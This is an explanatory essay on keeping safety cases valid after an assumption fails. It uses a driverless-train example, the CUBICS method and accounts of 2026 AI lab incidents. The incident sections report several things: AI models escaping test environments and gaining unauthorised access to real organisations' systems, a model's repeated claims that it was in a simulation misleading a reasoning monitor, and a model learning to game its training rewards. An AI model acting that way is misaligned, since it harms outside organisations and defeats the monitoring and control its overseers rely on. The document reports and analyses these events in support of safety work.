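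A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, Claims 3 to 6 have hardly been tested, and the low rating is weak evidence that they are true. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. The August report comes closer than most, since readers can at least trace which claims depend on which. But nobody outside the company can check a rating of "somewhat unlikely", and METR's agreement applies only to the models of July 2026. For a more capable model, Anthropic would need better evidence for the claims METR found weak.

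## What happens to a case after an assumption fails

Every safety case has a time limit like the one on METR's agreement, because engineers write it at one time and people rely on it later. The operator therefore needs a way to notice when an assumption becomes false and should decide in advance how to respond.

### Links, indicators and responses

Change impact analysis means finding everything a change affects. For a safety case, it starts with a record of which claims use each assumption. When an assumption fails, engineers mark the claims directly above it, then the claims that depend on those, until they reach the top claim or a claim with enough other support. They can also use the record before a planned change. If the railway wants to replace its camera, for example, they can look up which evidence came from the old one.

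These links don't help if nobody notices the failure. Each assumption therefore needs an indicator, which is something measurable that would change if the assumption became false. It also needs a response that begins when the indicator passes a set level. The table shows how the railway might do this for the driverless train.

| Assumption | Claims that use it | Indicator | Response decided beforehand |
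|---|---|---|---|
| The test images represent the line. | Camera claim and top claim | Weather or seasons missing from the test images | Run at reduced speed until engineers have tested the camera in those conditions. |
| The two detectors miss obstacles independently. | Top claim | Obstacles that both detectors missed, found by inspecting the track | Run at reduced speed and test both detectors together. |
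| Every obstacle is on the track when the train is 250 metres away. | Top claim | Animals seen crossing close to a train | Run at reduced speed on that stretch until it has a fence. |
| The train stays on the named line. | All claims | Route orders | Keep the train off other lines until they have their own case. |

A trigger level that rarely causes false alarms can also miss real failures. Suppose the railway slows the train if the camera missed at least 2 of the last 20 obstacles that the lidar reported. If the camera's true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, a group of 20 obstacles causes a false alarm only about once in 5,000 times. But if snow has raised the miss rate to 1 in 10, the same rule detects the change only 61 per cent of the time. Requiring at least 2 misses in 40 obstacles instead raises this to 92 per cent, but obstacles are so rare that collecting 40 could take years. The rule also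 doesn't count obstacles that both detectors miss. Watching for snow is much better because the railway can act before the camera has missed anything, but the railway has to know that snow matters.

### How much worse can each part get?

Failure rates can also change gradually, and many changes are too small to matter. In his theses at Mälardalen University, Omar Jaradat combined safety contracts with sensitivity analysis of fault trees to decide when a case needs maintenance. For each basic event, engineers calculate how high its probability can rise before the top event's probability exceeds its limit, keeping the other basic events' probabilities fixed. They record this value in a contract and link it to the claims that depend on it. If the event's probability later exceeds the recorded value, they know which claims to review.

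For the train's camera, the highest acceptable miss rate is approximately:

C_max ≈ (T − B) / L

The limit on the probability of the top event is 2 in 10,000. With the improved detectors and brake, the camera and lidar each have a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and the brake has a failure rate of 1 in 10 million. If the other two rates stayed the same, either detector's miss rate could rise to almost 1 in 5, or the brake's failure rate could rise almost two-thousandfold, before the top event's probability exceeded the limit.

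Only one of these margins can safely be used at a time. If both detectors miss 1 obstacle in 10 in snow, each is well within its own margin, but the train fails fifty times as often as its limit allows. If the two detectors get worse together, neither may miss more than about 1 obstacle in 70 for the train to stay within its limit. Engineers who suspect a common cause should put that stricter value in both contracts, even though it will lead to more reviews.

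### Updating confidence from operating data

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers monitor a system throughout its life, look for gaps in its safety argument and update the case as the system or its surroundings change. According to *CUBICS*, monitors in service usually report only whether the system has violated a constraint, so engineers can't tell from these reports how much their confidence should change.

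CUBICS provides a way to calculate the change for a learned component. The component can first run in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs without controlling anything. Engineers divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate of the component's reliability for each. They use subjective logic, so each estimate includes its uncertainty. When the current situation is uncertain, the system divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if a detector misses a person when there is an 80 per cent chance that it is raining and a 20 per cent chance that it is dry, the system adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

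In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates for eight situations approached the failure rates the researchers chose. The researchers then applied the method to an object detector, using 10,000 labelled images of driving. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Conditions | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
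| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The overall rate doesn't show the poor result in fog because only 22 of the people appeared in fog. With so few people, the fog estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Replacing a pessimistic assumption with an optimistic one raises the fog estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 but barely changes the estimate for clear days.

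The paper is too cautious in treating fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more data. If the detector found 65 per cent of people in fog, the chance of it finding 5 or fewer out of 22 would be below 1 in 10,000, assuming independent detections. The detections may not be independent, since several of the 22 people could be in the same image, but the result is bad enough to justify keeping a vehicle out of fog while engineers collect more data.

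CUBICS is less suited to detecting a new failure, because old observations count as much as recent ones. Suppose the train's camera has missed 50 of 10,000 obstacles in rain. Its lens coating then wears out, and its miss rate jumps to 1 in 10. After another 500 obstacles, it has missed 100 of 10,500. The overall miss rate is still within the limit of 1 in 100, although the current rate is ten times that limit. A separate count of the last 500 would show the problem. The method also can't warn about situations that nobody has listed. Its results so far come from a simulation and a fixed set of images, so the updating still needs a trial on a system in service.

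### Test environments that were not offline

Anthropic uses exercises in simulated networks to test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks. It runs these tests without the usual safeguards to find out what the model itself can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that built some of the tests, believed the environments had no internet access, and the models were told this. Some environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

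On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had found three previously undetected incidents among 141,006 runs. In each one, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

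Anthropic also wrongly assumed that its review covered every transcript in which a model could have reached the internet. It found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents, all in evaluations built by Irregular, and no others of similar severity. The original assumption had therefore been false in some tests for about six months before Anthropic stopped them.

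Anthropic hadn't published a safety case for these tests, but its accounts make it possible to work out which claims relied on isolation.

| Claim | Did it rely on isolation? | Status after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can safely test models without their usual safeguards. | Yes | False for the runs in which models entered outside systems |
| It is enough to review a sample of most test transcripts afterwards. | Yes, because a later review can't prevent harm outside the test | Unsupported until Anthropic can show that the environments are sealed |
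| The tests do not endanger Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. | No, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to either | Still supported |
| Safeguards on released models would stop similar behaviour. | No | Largely supported, since one product's safeguards would have blocked all three of the incidents first reported and another's would have blocked two |

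The discovery also affected claims about the models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It had rerun parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Those audits are part of the evidence in its August risk report, so the failure weakens the claims that rely on them as well as the claims about containment.

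One of the new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The model and the monitor were meant to be separate protections, but the same false statements undermined both. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

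Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Outside partners have resumed cyber evaluations under new practices. They must verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and run a monitor that ends any exercise that exceeds those limits. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most have restarted, but at the end of August some were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

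Anthropic now asks partners to tell a model that it should not access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction no longer assumes that the environment is disconnected, so it remains valid if the environment turns out to be connected. In that case, the old wording would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

### OpenAI's training pauses

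OpenAI responded to its own incident by slowing development. On 7 August, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow work on Astra until it had the safeguards required by its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

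Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

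At the end of September, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, links this pause to a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened its defences and was resuming frontier training. It had built offline environments for training and evaluation, and had used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in them. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

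By November, OpenAI had added an indicator and an automatic response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extends the company's protections from research to internal and external deployment. An automatic stop could have reduced the time that Anthropic's assumption was false from months to a few moments, unless the fault that opened the connection also disabled the monitoring.

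### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI also wants developers to examine their assumptions before a training run begins. The guidelines in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, call for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

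The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone who didn't help write it then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and sets out both in a written dissent. The training team has to respond. The document and the dissent go to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

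A required dissent is a practical way to find defeaters, because one person has the job of looking for them. Individual vetoes also let a single worried leader stop a run without persuading the others. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model and may share its assumptions. 卜 reports that the guidelines would give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and give auditors enough access to check it. That access would protect more if the auditors were independent of the company and had the authority to stop a run.

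The guidelines require the company to prepare a plan for pausing every affected run, and to carry out the plan as soon as a finding, such as a new security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, because the run stops before anyone has proved that the assumption is false.

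凤凰网 reports that developers should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated and any answers it graded, which amounts to change impact analysis for training. Suppose a developer discovers that model A was misaligned after A had graded the answers used to train model B, and B had written training examples for model C. The safety cases for B and C now contain a doubtful assumption, even if neither mentions A. A record of these uses would identify the affected models, but the developer would still need experiments, such as retraining without the suspect data, to learn how much harm A had caused.

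### Do developers revise their cases only after incidents?

One serious objection to safety cases for frontier models is that developers correct their assumptions only after an incident, and the events of 2026 support it. Anthropic did not check whether its tests were sealed until after OpenAI's models had escaped. Its pre-release tests now cover the situations in its own incidents, but Anthropic concedes that earlier tests did not and that other gaps probably remain.

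In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against using safety cases to decide when AI development should stop. Westover compares this policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decision will depend on judgement without a principled basis, made by people under pressure to continue. Westover expects the policy to legitimise companies that carry on dangerously, and would prefer immediate limits on the use of AI for AI research.

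Stating an assumption can make its failure traceable. If a case says that the test environment is offline and lists the claims that rely on this, its owner knows which claims to reconsider as soon as somebody finds a connection. Without that record, a company may fix the connection but leave the claims about monitoring or the model's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic took about two months to replace its first explanation of the incidents with its current one. A list of claims could have shown earlier which conclusions needed experiments, though the experiments behind that change would still have been necessary.

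Developers have also acted on warning signs before an incident. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In the spring, it found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for repair. However, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

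The reply is therefore strongest for failures that a company can detect early or repair afterwards. Traceability would help little after a catastrophe, and in that case Westover's argument for stopping well before the point of danger is more convincing. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer that argument because they apply before and during training, while the policy Westover criticises concerns deployment. But they let the company's own leaders decide what risk is acceptable.

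Westover also warns that if a bad test result can halt a company's work, the company has a reason to run fewer tests that might produce one. The same incentive applies to every indicator in a safety case. A regulator could reduce it by specifying in advance which tests a company must run and treating a missing result as a failed assumption.
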